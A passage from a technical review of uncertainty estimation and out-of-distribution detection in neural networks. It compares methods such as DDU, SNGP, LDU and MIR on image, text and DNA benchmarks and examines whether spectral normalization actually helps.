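The density at (2,0) is about a quarter of the density at (0,0). The density at (0,8) is lower than at (2,0) by a factor of roughly e³⁰, or more than ten trillion. A density threshold can therefore separate the first two points from the last two, and entropy can then separate (0,0) from (2,0).

The separation is this clear because the classes are close together. If their centres were 16 apart, the point halfway between them would have a log density of −33.8, almost as low as that of (0,8). An ambiguous input can therefore look unfamiliar if the training data contained few ambiguous examples. The features of many such examples would widen the fitted Gaussians and raise the density between the classes.

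Mukhoti and colleagues also argue against using a single network's entropy to detect unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble's entropy is its members' average entropy plus their disagreement, so if two inputs have the same ensemble entropy, the one with more disagreement has the lower average. At least one member must then have lower entropy on that input than on the other. The better disagreement indicates that an input is unfamiliar, the less reason there is to trust a single member's entropy. In the earlier example of two networks that disagree about a cat, each has an entropy of only 0.056, so its prediction would look confident on its own.

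The Gaussians could also supply class probabilities through Bayes's rule, which would make the softmax layer redundant. But one set of Gaussians generally cannot be best for both purposes. The log-likelihood of a feature vector z with label y splits into two parts:

log q(y, z) = log q(y|z) + log q(z)

The first part measures classification and the second measures density. Fitting one Gaussian per class maximizes their sum, so each part may be lower than if it were maximized alone.

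This can happen when some examples are mislabelled. Suppose there is one feature, the classes are centred at 0 and 10 with a variance of 1, and annotators mislabel 4 per cent of the examples. The fitted means are then 0.4 and 9.6, and both fitted variances are 4.84. At 0, the label of the class centred at 10 should have a probability of 4 per cent, but the fitted Gaussians give it less than 0.01 per cent. A softmax layer trained on the same feature can come close to 4 per cent. The fitted density is also too high between the classes. At 5, where there are almost no data, it is about a quarter of its value at 0, when it should be less than a hundred-thousandth.

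On CIFAR-10, the Gaussians classified almost as accurately as the softmax layer (95.88 against 95.97 per cent), but their calibration error was 4.12 per cent, compared with 2.23 per cent for the softmax layer before temperature scaling.

### Results on image benchmarks

Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results of 25 runs. Two of the three OOD sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, contain everyday photographs and are harder to tell apart from CIFAR-10 than house numbers are. The table gives the AUROC for each set:

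| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 96.0% |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 94.6% |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 96.0% |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 96.0% |
| Ensemble of five (entropy) | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 96.6% |

DDU did best among the single networks on all three sets, although its lead over SNGP on CIFAR-100 was only 0.002. It roughly matched the ensemble, with a better score on Tiny ImageNet and a worse one on CIFAR-100.

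Trained on CIFAR-100, DDU reached an AUROC of 0.875 against SVHN, compared with 0.857 for SNGP, 0.795 for the ensemble and 0.774 for softmax. Against Tiny ImageNet, DDU and the ensemble scored almost the same, at 0.831 and 0.830. DDU also outperformed the other single-network methods with three other architectures, though sometimes by a smaller margin. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC against SVHN was 0.948, compared with 0.938 for softmax entropy.

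The largest test used ImageNet, with ImageNet-O as the OOD set. ImageNet-O contains photographs of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes, selected because a standard ResNet-50 classified them confidently. For a ResNet-50, softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.514, barely better than chance. An ensemble of three reached 0.624 at best. DDU reached 0.713, which means that in nearly three of every ten pairs of one ImageNet and one ImageNet-O image, it ranked the ImageNet-O image as more familiar. Selecting images that a ResNet-50 classified confidently puts softmax at a disadvantage, so its gap to DDU would probably be smaller on an ordinary selection of unfamiliar photographs.

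### How strong the SNGP baseline was

DDU's lead over SNGP on house numbers depends on which SNGP score one uses. Mukhoti and colleagues drew random logits, averaged the softmax outputs and took the entropy of the average, which gave 0.940. Liu and colleagues used the same architecture and reported 0.960 with the highest softmax probability as the score, and 0.984 with the Dempster-Shafer metric, which is higher than DDU's 0.979. The two groups' plain softmax networks scored almost the same (0.944 and 0.946), so an easier test probably doesn't explain the better SNGP results.

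These figures undermine the claim that DDU detects house numbers better than SNGP, but they do not show that SNGP is better, since the two methods' best scores come from different experiments and differ by only 0.005. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, Liu and colleagues reported 0.902 for SNGP using the highest softmax probability as the score, which is lower than the 0.911 in the DDU comparison. DDU is still attractive if it does about as well as SNGP, because fitting a Gaussian after training is simpler than training a Gaussian process with the network.

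Mukhoti and colleagues also fitted Gaussians to the features of a network trained with SNGP's output layer. This raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.940 to 0.965, but lowered it against CIFAR-100 from 0.911 to 0.900. Features from a softmax-trained network did better on both datasets. The Gaussian process layer was therefore not needed to produce good features, at least with this scoring method.

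### How much the constraint contributed

DDU changes both the score and the training. To separate the two, Mukhoti and colleagues also fitted Gaussians to Wide ResNets trained without spectral normalization. The AUROC results were:

| Training set and OOD set | Entropy, no spectral normalization | Density, no spectral normalization | Density, with spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.979 |
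| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.781 | 0.831 |

In the first row, density and spectral normalization contributed about equally to the gain. In the next three, nearly all of the gain came from density. The last row is the best evidence for spectral normalization, because density without it did worse than entropy, and adding it raised the AUROC by 0.050.

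These results do not fit well with the paper's description of feature regularization as "crucial", if that means spectral normalization. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that the residual connections may matter more, since an unconstrained Wide ResNet still has them. <br>

The evidence that residual connections matter is a comparison with VGG-16, an older architecture without them. Trained on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 had a density AUROC of 0.893 against SVHN, and spectral normalization raised this only to 0.896. An ensemble of five VGG-16 networks reached 0.928, whereas density had matched the ensemble with the Wide ResNet. But the two architectures also differ in depth, width and accuracy, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of residual connections. Doing so would require adding or removing them in otherwise identical networks.

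### Dirty-MNIST and choosing images to label

Standard benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, so a score that doesn't distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones can still do well on them. Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST to show this problem. They used a generative model to blend pairs of handwritten digits into images that could plausibly be read in several ways, and sampled each image's labels from the class probabilities that an ensemble of classifiers predicted for that image. Dirty-MNIST combines 60,000 of these images with the 60,000 ordinary MNIST training digits.

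The DDU paper tested three networks trained on Dirty-MNIST, a dataset of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the OOD set. Softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84 for all three, because many pictures of clothing had the same entropy as ambiguous digits. The AUROC of feature density was 0.714 for LeNet (a small early network), 0.890 for VGG-16 and 0.999 for a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization. Density was similar for clear and ambiguous digits, as it should be, since both were in the training data. The test did not include a ResNet-18 without spectral normalization, so it does not show what spectral normalization contributed.

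The distinction has a practical use in active learning, where a model repeatedly chooses which images a person should label next. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled MNIST digits, added the five most uncertain images at a time and retrained the network after each addition. With ordinary digits to choose from, the number of labels needed for 90 per cent accuracy was:

| Score used to choose images | Labels needed |
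|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 245 |
| Ensemble of three, entropy | 185 |
| DDU density | 160 |
| Ensemble of three, mutual information | 155 |

They then made the choice harder by including 60,000 ambiguous digits and only 1,000 ordinary ones. DDU reached 70 per cent accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy never got above about 50 per cent. Selecting by entropy tends to pick ambiguous digits, and labelling those does little to improve the network. DDU also did much better than DUQ and SNGP, which do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. This is stronger evidence for using two scores than the OOD benchmarks provide, although the proportion of ambiguous images was deliberately extreme.

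### Why the density is hard to estimate

A Gaussian over 640 features has a covariance matrix with 205,120 distinct entries. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class to estimate them from, but CIFAR-100 has only 500. With 500 images, the features vary in at most 499 independent directions around their mean, which leaves at least 141 directions with no measured variance. The estimated matrix then has no inverse, which the density formula requires, so the formula cannot be used without modification.

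The usual remedy is to add a small number ε to the variance in every direction. In the 141 empty directions, the score then divides squared distances by ε alone. If ε is tiny, a slight deviation in one of these directions can outweigh a large deviation elsewhere. The active learning experiments began with about two images per class, so their early density scores must have depended heavily on such a correction. Those scores may still have been useful, because they would then mostly measure how far an image lies from the few directions in which the labelled images vary.

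The same problem complicates one of DDU's basic checks. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows, so Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on increasing shares of Dirty-MNIST. The average log density of test images rose from about −270 trillion with 1 per cent of the data to −1,279 with 10 per cent. But a ResNet-18 has 512 features, and 1 per cent of Dirty-MNIST is only about 120 images per class, so much of the rise probably came from covariance matrices becoming invertible rather than from what the network had learned. The rise on CIFAR-10, from −1,290 with 20 per cent of the data to −325 with all of it, is more convincing because both training sets had more images per class than features.

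Even an invertible covariance matrix fits the training images better than new ones. If the features were exactly Gaussian, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of the training images from their class mean would be about 640. For new images from the same class, it would be about 734 with 5,000 training images per class and about 1,786 with 1,000. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the 99 per cent level on the training images. In the Gaussian example with 5,000 images per class, a threshold that accepts 99 per cent of the training images would reject more than half of new familiar ones. Held-out familiar images would give a better threshold. AUROC does not use a threshold, so it does not reveal this problem.

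Sharing one covariance matrix among all classes makes estimation much easier, since every training image contributes to it. But the classes may vary most in different directions. Suppose class A has a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and class B has the reverse. The shared matrix has a variance of 5 in both directions, so a point 4 units to the right of A's mean and one 4 units above it get the same squared distance from A, 3.2. With A's own matrix, the squared distances are about 1.8 and 16, and only the second point looks unusual.

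Mukhoti and colleagues compared the two choices on the same networks:

| Training set and OOD set | Shared matrix | One matrix per class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.829 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.925 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 0.689 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O (ResNet-50) | 0.617 | 0.713 |

The shared matrix was better at detecting house numbers, but separate matrices were much better at detecting everyday photographs. Separate matrices did better even on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have fewer images per class than the networks have features. The best choice therefore depends on the OOD inputs, which are usually unknown in advance.

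### The objection about many classes

DDU needs much more memory and computation when there are many classes. Liu and colleagues call methods such as DDU and DUE "computationally prohibitive" for such tasks and give ImageNet as an example, though DDU's ImageNet results show that this is too strong. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so separate covariance matrices for ImageNet's thousand classes contain about 4.2 billion numbers, compared with roughly 25 million weights in the network. Computing the density takes about 4.2 billion multiplications per image, close to the number needed to run the network. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes and 640 features, it takes only about 4 million.

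SNGP avoids this memory use on ImageNet by sharing one 1,024 × 1,024 matrix across all classes instead of using the separate matrices required in theory. DDU could save memory in the same way, but its AUROC on ImageNet-O would fall from 0.713 to 0.617. The two methods have not been compared directly at this scale, because Liu and colleagues tested SNGP's accuracy and calibration on ImageNet but not its OOD detection, and the DDU experiments on ImageNet did not include SNGP.

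## The case for leaving the network unconstrained

Without spectral normalization, Gaussians that Mukhoti and colleagues fitted to the features of an ordinary Wide ResNet separated CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.961. If ordinary features hold that much information, reading them better or training them differently may be easier than constraining the whole network. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) add in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that tying features to a poorly chosen input distance could make a network too sensitive to irrelevant changes.

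### The concentration argument

Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, go further and argue that a small Lipschitz constant increases feature collapse. They rely on a standard theorem. Suppose the inputs X follow a Gaussian distribution with variance σ² in every direction, and a function f with Lipschitz constant K turns each input into a single number. Then for every t above 0

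P( |f(X) − average of f(X)| > t ) ≤ 2 exp( −t² / (2K²σ²) )

With σ = 1 and K = 1, at most 2.2 per cent of the values lie more than 3 from their average. Reducing K to 0.1 shrinks that distance to 0.3, so a smaller K forces the values closer together. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, which introduced the DDAR method in 2024, repeats this argument and its conclusion.

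The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Feature collapse is a loss of relative distance, which K alone does not measure. For example, multiplying every feature by ten raises K tenfold but leaves all relative distances unchanged.

The theorem also applies to only one number at a time, while a feature vector contains hundreds. For example, the function that returns its input unchanged has K = 1 and preserves every distance. If the input is a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian with σ = 1, each coordinate nearly always stays within 3 of its average, as the theorem requires, but two random inputs are typically about 78 apart.

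A large K does not protect against collapse either. The theorem limits how far values can spread, and a function that maps every input to the same point satisfies it for any K. Removing the bound allows the features to spread out but does not ensure that they do.

The argument is partly valid for an output layer with a fixed length scale. The kernel exp(−r²/2) gives two feature vectors at distance 0.1 a similarity of 0.995, so if a network squeezed all its features into a region that small, every input would look similar to the training data. The constrained methods already address this. DUE learns its length scale, DDU measures distance relative to the spread of the training features, and the image version of SNGP rescales each feature vector before applying the kernel.

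### Learned prototypes

LDU, the method Franchi and colleagues propose, can work even if this argument for it fails. It inserts a layer of trained vectors, called prototypes, between the feature extractor and the output layer. This layer computes the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and each prototype, and the output layer classifies the input from an exponential function of these cosines. One extra loss term pushes the prototypes apart, and another discourages the network from relying on a single one. A small additional network learns to predict the classifier's loss on each training example, and its output serves as the uncertainty score.

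For distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN, Franchi and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.872 for LDU with 128 prototypes, compared with 0.851 for an ensemble, 0.845 for SNGP and 0.803 for softmax. LDU's AUROC depended heavily on the number of prototypes but did not rise steadily with it, falling from 0.848 with 16 to 0.813 with 32. The classifiers were all 88 to 90 per cent accurate, while those in the DDU experiments reached 96 per cent, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate networks.

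The better evidence for LDU comes from semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. On synthetic driving scenes, a Lipschitz constraint lowered the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 68.9 to 54.0 per cent. LDU reached 69.3 per cent, and it detected unfamiliar objects slightly better than an ensemble (0.882 against 0.871) in a quarter of the time per image. A defender of the constraint could reply that a bound that reduces overlap this much is too tight, since the SNGP paper recommends loosening the bound until the network is expressive enough.

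A more basic reply is that the prototypes come after the feature extractor, so they cannot undo feature collapse. The new loss terms can shape the extractor during training, but only using familiar inputs. Franchi and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee separate features for OOD inputs. In their two moons experiment, LDU was uncertain only between the two crescents after ordinary training. It became uncertain away from the data only after they trained the uncertainty network a second time, on artificial outliers.

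DDAR keeps the prototypes but replaces the uncertainty network with DUQ's distance to a class centroid, and drops DUQ's gradient penalty. It was uncertain far from the two moons without any outliers. Its AUROC results were close to those of the constrained methods:

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | Questions to a chatbot (CLINC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.928 | 0.763 | 0.897 |
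| DUQ | 0.939 | 0.777 | 0.917 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.821 | 0.969 |
| DDU | 0.936 | 0.826 | – |
| DDAR, 256 prototypes | 0.949 | 0.829 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.947 | 0.832 | 0.964 |

If DDAR matched SNGP without spectral normalization, that would support leaving the network unconstrained, but the experimental set-up makes it hard to be sure that it did. According to the paper, the image classifiers used the same small, fully connected network as the two moons test, which is difficult to reconcile with accuracies near 96 per cent on CIFAR-10. That network has residual connections, as does BERT, the language model in the chatbot test, so these experiments do not test the paper's claim that DDAR works without residual connections.

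The paper's proof that DDAR preserves distance is also incomplete. It gives an upper bound on how much the prototype layer can stretch distances, but no lower bound. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the feature vectors (1, 0) and (1000, 0) have the same similarity to every prototype.

### Reading an earlier layer

Inputs that have different features at one layer of a network may have the same features at a later layer. An earlier layer may therefore still contain information that the final features have lost, and extracting that information doesn't require retraining the network.

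In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) choose the layer by measuring neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and co-authors found in classifiers trained well past the point of fitting their training data. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, and these points spread out at equal angles around their common average. The output layer's weight vectors line up with the class points, and the classifier chooses the class whose point is nearest. Neural collapse concerns training images of the same class, so it differs from feature collapse, which can affect any clearly different inputs, including OOD ones.

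The method has four steps:

1. At each layer, divide the variance of the features within classes by their total variance. A ratio below 0.2 counts as collapsed.
2. Among the layers that have not collapsed, choose the one at which assigning each validation image to the nearest class average is most accurate.
3. Compress that layer's output to a shorter vector.
4. Fit one Gaussian per class to detect OOD inputs, and a new linear output layer to predict the class.

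In the earlier two-class example, the variance within classes is 2 (1 in each direction) and the distance between the centres adds 4, so the ratio is 2/6, or 0.33. If training halved the standard deviations, the ratio would fall to 0.11.

With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, Jimenez and Katzfuss found that spectral normalization delayed collapse until the final layer. Without it, collapse began earlier, but several layers before that point classified the images about as well as the final one. They then repeated DDU's test with clear and ambiguous digits, using pictures of clothing as the OOD set:

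| Network | Digits vs clothing (density) | Clear vs ambiguous digits (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, spectral normalization | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18, earlier layer | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, earlier layer | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The three ResNet-18 results for clothing are too close to perfect to distinguish the methods. VGG-16 is more informative because it lacks the residual connections that the theory behind spectral normalization requires. An earlier layer of this network separated digits from clothing almost perfectly, so the poor density scores for VGG-16 in the DDU paper do not necessarily mean that the network had lost the relevant information.

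Jimenez and Katzfuss's main results on CIFAR-10 concern familiar images. Their method reduced a Wide ResNet's calibration error from 2.3 to 0.5 per cent and its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while spectral normalization reduced the calibration error only to 2.2 per cent. But they replaced the output layer only in their own version, so the improvement may have little to do with the choice of layer. In the earlier DDU experiments, temperature scaling had reduced a similar network's calibration error to 0.85 per cent.

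A defender of the constraint can also object to how the method chooses a layer. Both measurements use familiar images, so neither shows whether a layer has discarded information that differs only for OOD inputs. Suppose a layer keeps only the first of two input variables, with class averages of −1 and 1 and a variance of 0.5 within each class. The ratio is 0.33, which passes the test, and the nearest average gives the right class about 92 per cent of the time, but the layer gives (1, 1000) and (1, 0) the same features.

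### Dividing features by their length

Jimenez and Katzfuss treat neural collapse as a warning sign, but Haas and co-authors reached nearly the opposite view in *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). They divided each feature vector by its length during training, which takes one line of code. The network can then separate classes only by the angles between their features, and neural collapse sets in much sooner.

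Haas and co-authors tested this on CIFAR-10 with DDU's density score, training each network 15 times from different starting weights. After 60 passes through the data, a ResNet-18 trained this way had an average AUROC of 0.938 against SVHN. The standard DDU version averaged 0.915 after 350 passes, though its classification accuracy was slightly higher (93.5 per cent compared with 92.7). The worst of the 15 runs improved more than the average, from 0.877 to 0.924. With a ResNet-50, the average against SVHN fell from 0.955 to 0.945, but the worst run again improved, as did the averages against CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

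Those networks all kept spectral normalization and DDU's two smaller changes, leaky ReLU and average pooling. A further experiment with ResNet-18, again with 60 passes and SVHN as the OOD set, varied the changes separately:

| Other changes to the network | Ordinary features | Features divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.932 |
| Leaky ReLU and average pooling | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.923 | 0.934 |
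| All | 0.912 | 0.938 |

Dividing each feature vector by its length helped in every row, and the best average came from a network without spectral normalization. Once the features had a fixed length, adding spectral normalization changed the average by +0.002 in one comparison and −0.006 in the other. For this network and this pair of datasets, length normalization made spectral normalization unnecessary.

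It is less clear that neural collapse is the reason. Over all of training, the AUROC rose as the class averages approached equal angles (the correlation between the AUROC and the remaining deviation was −0.89). But both improve as a network learns, so they would probably be correlated even if neither affected the other. After the first 150 passes through the training data, there was no correlation. The published version of the paper, *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describes the collapse only as "linked to" better detection, not as the sole mechanism.

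Both views of neural collapse can be right for different inputs. If the features of a class shrink to a point, an OOD input that lands even slightly away from it becomes easy to detect, but one that lands on it becomes impossible to detect. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* relies on the first case. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), its detector checks how closely an input's features align with the weight vector of the predicted class and also accounts for the features' length.

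Normalization does not rule out feature collapse. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* reports it in networks trained with a related technique that normalizes the logits instead of the features. The paper proposes adding a loss term that makes the features distance-aware. This supports the constraint's defenders in seeking distance-aware features, but not in using spectral normalization to get them.

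### Features that can reconstruct the input

Another way to resist collapse is to require the features to retain information about the input. Postels and colleagues do this in a method they call MIR ("maximally informative representations"). A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the image from the features, and training penalizes its errors. If two images have the same features, the decoder gives the same output for both, so its two errors must add up to at least the distance between the images. MIR then fits Gaussians to the features, as DDU does.

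This is closer to the bi-Lipschitz condition than it may appear. Let the decoder have Lipschitz constant K_D, and suppose that it reconstructs x and x′ with an error of at most e each. By the triangle inequality,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ ( ‖x − x′‖ − 2e ) / K_D

With perfect reconstruction, the feature extractor has a lower bound of 1/K_D without any limit on its own weights. But training reduces the reconstruction error e only for familiar images. For an OOD image, e may be so large that the lower bound becomes negative and so guarantees nothing.

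Postels and colleagues compared MIR with the constrained methods, using a small fully connected network for clothing and digits and a ResNet-18 for photographs. The AUROC results were:

| Method | Clothing vs digits | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.732 | 0.831 | 0.674 |
| DUE | 0.682 | 0.843 | 0.713 |
| DDU | 0.908 | 0.690 | 0.689 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.853 | 0.761 |
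| MIR | 0.990 | 0.850 | 0.722 |

MIR was far ahead on the simple grey images but had no advantage over SNGP on photographs. As the reconstruction penalty increased, detection improved for models trained on digits but worsened with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Postels and colleagues suspect that it worsened because models of the full image distribution are poor at distinguishing these two datasets, so storing more about the image does not help. Franchi and colleagues also found MIR weak on this pair, with an AUROC of 0.757, below softmax.

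Invertible networks retain information by design, but they can still distort distances badly, as in the earlier ten-block example. Postels and colleagues left them out of the comparison because they restrict the architecture and often train unstably. They also left out contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell individual images apart, because it needs very large batches and long training.

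### Gaussian scores on large pretrained networks

All the experiments so far used fairly small datasets. Many current applications start from a large network that someone else has already trained, and changing its training is usually not an option. In their 2025 comparison of 44 such networks for ImageNet, Müller and Hein averaged results over five OOD datasets. The figures are the share of OOD images that each score missed when it accepted 95 per cent of familiar images:

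| Score | OOD images missed |
|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 52.7% |
| Distance to the nearest training features | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance after dividing features by length | 34.9% |

The last score outperformed the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on all but three of the networks. Here the division came after training, so the features must already have contained information that the standard Gaussian fit used poorly.

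What the network had trained on often mattered even more. Several architectures appear in the comparison both with and without earlier training on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with roughly 21,000 categories. For three of them, the share of missed images with length normalization was:

| Network | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k first |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 44.6% | 24.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 46.7% | 32.5% |
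| SwinV2-B | 40.1% | 26.7% |

Broad training makes a network more likely to keep distinctions that it could discard for a narrower task. It may also make the test easier, because objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes can still be among the 21,000 categories the network has already learned.

These networks can provide a useful distance score without spectral normalization. The comparison includes no constrained versions of them, so it is unknown whether the constraint would improve that score. There is plenty of room for improvement, even with a strong network such as ConvNeXtV2-B. Its best Gaussian score missed 1.3 per cent of images from iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) but 46.9 per cent of those from SSB-hard, whose categories closely resemble ImageNet's.

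*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the difficulty to unusual training images. In an ordinary ResNet-50, some training features lie far from the rest and closer to OOD features than to most familiar ones. Moving these extreme values inwards to a chosen percentile cut by 5.65 percentage points the share of iNaturalist images that a nearest-neighbour score missed. As with length normalization, the improvement came from adjusting the existing features.

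Results from pretrained networks are a poor guide to classifiers trained from scratch on one narrow kind of image. *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports that ordinary supervised training on a single domain causes an especially severe loss of feature dimensions. No scoring method can recover distinctions lost this way, so these classifiers have the most to gain from a change in training, whether spectral normalization or an alternative.

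## Does preserving distance improve the uncertainty scores?

To find out whether the constraint causes the better scores, researchers have to add or remove it and keep the rest of the method the same. In DDU's ablation, the constraint clearly improved scores on some pairs of datasets but not on others. Liu and colleagues ran a fuller ablation for SNGP in 2022. They trained networks with spectral normalization only, the Gaussian process layer only, both, and neither, on images, text and DNA, and averaged ten runs of each.

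### SNGP on images

The image tests used a Wide ResNet, with the highest softmax probability as the score. The AUROC results were:

| Network | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| GP layer only | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
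| Both (SNGP) | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| GP layer with gradient penalty | 0.939 | 0.900 | 0.777 | 0.789 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the Gaussian process (GP) layer. Spectral normalization made almost no difference with a softmax layer, but softmax ignores distance, so comparing the two networks with a GP layer is more informative. With that layer, spectral normalization lowered one AUROC by 0.004, left one unchanged and raised the other two by 0.011 and 0.001. The gain of 0.011 is uncertain because the reported spread was about 0.02 for each network. If that spread is a standard deviation over the ten runs, the gain is only about 1.2 times its standard error.

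Calibration followed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, the GP layer reduced calibration error from 2.8 to 1.7 per cent, and adding spectral normalization left it at 1.7.

The last row shows results for the other constraint, DUQ's two-sided gradient penalty, used with SNGP's output layer. The penalty lowered the AUROC on all four pairs, by as much as 0.058, so a constraint meant to preserve distance can make detection worse.

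Liu and colleagues also combined each network with dropout, with ensembling and with AugMix, a data augmentation method that trains the network on distorted copies of its images. The next table gives the change in AUROC against SVHN when spectral normalization was added to a network that already had a GP layer:

| Combined with | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.004 | +0.011 |
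| Dropout | −0.007 | +0.015 |
| Ensembling | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| AugMix | −0.002 | +0.015 |

The signs are consistent within each column, so spectral normalization may slightly hurt on CIFAR-10 and slightly help on CIFAR-100. AugMix had a larger effect than spectral normalization on both datasets. It raised the AUROC of the network with only a GP layer from 0.964 to 0.978 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.835 to 0.855 on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues argue that augmentation also makes features distance aware, and say that it narrowed the gap between the networks with and without spectral normalization. On CIFAR-100, the calibration gap did narrow, but the AUROC gap grew from 0.011 to 0.015.

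These results do not rule out a benefit from preserving distance. The spectral bound was loose, and batch normalization can undo much of the rescaling, so the constrained and unconstrained networks may have preserved distances about equally well. The ablation tables include no measure of distance preservation to check this. The score is also an imprecise test, because the highest softmax probability depends on distance from the decision boundary as well as on the variance. The ablation therefore shows only that spectral normalization adds little to this kind of image classifier.

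### SNGP on text and DNA

Spectral normalization did more outside images. CLINC, a set of requests to a chatbot, has 150 kinds of request with 150 training sentences each, and 1,500 OOD requests that fit none of them. The DNA test used sequences from ten classes of bacteria for training and from 60 others as OOD inputs. The 60 were discovered later, to imitate a laboratory that keeps meeting new species. The AUROC results were:

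| Network | CLINC | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.897 | 0.640 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.922 | 0.658 |
| GP layer only | 0.941 | 0.654 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.969 | 0.672 |

On CLINC, adding spectral normalization to the GP layer cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 5.9 to 3.1 per cent. The difference is about six times its standard error if the reported spread is again a standard deviation. The GP layer contributed more, cutting the share by 4.4 percentage points on its own, against 2.5 for spectral normalization alone. Only the combination improved calibration. The calibration error was 2.4 per cent for the ordinary network, 7.5 with the GP layer alone, 3.7 with spectral normalization alone and 1.4 with both.

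The bi-Lipschitz argument does not explain why text should benefit more than images. Numerical distance is arguably a worse guide to meaning in text, where one added "not" can reverse a sentence, than in photographs. There are at least three other possible explanations:

- **The network.** BERT, the language model in the CLINC test, has residual blocks that keep the same number of dimensions, and it has no batch normalization. A Wide ResNet differs on both counts. Spectral normalization may simply have a stronger effect on BERT.
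- **The amount of data.** CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, CIFAR-100 has 500 and CLINC has 150 sentences. The change in AUROC from adding spectral normalization to the GP layer was −0.004 and +0.011 against SVHN, and +0.028 on CLINC. Less data leaves the network more freedom that a constraint could usefully remove, but three datasets that differ in so many ways are weak evidence for this.
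- **Ordinary regularization.** Spectral normalization limits the weights, and limiting the weights often helps a network generalize whether or not it preserves distance.

The bacteria results best fit the last explanation, regularization. With an ordinary output layer, spectral normalization raised accuracy from 84.4 to 85.6 per cent and cut the calibration error from 4.9 to 2.5 per cent. The network was a one-dimensional convolutional network, and if it had no residual connections, the theorem would give no lower bound on its feature distances. Regularization explains the CLINC results less fully, since spectral normalization alone raised the AUROC there but lowered accuracy from 96.5 to 95.4 per cent. A proper test would compare spectral normalization with another regularizer and measure how well each network preserves distance.

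### Residual connections without a limit on the weights

The bi-Lipschitz recipe has two ingredients, residual connections and a limit on the weights. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) tested them separately. They compared networks with neither ingredient, with residual connections only and with both, using two output layers. One was DUE's Gaussian process. The other was NatPN (natural posterior network), which estimates the density of the training features and converts it into an evidence count n(x). The predicted probabilities are then

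p(x) = ( n₀ · p₀ + n(x) · p_net(x) ) / ( n₀ + n(x) )

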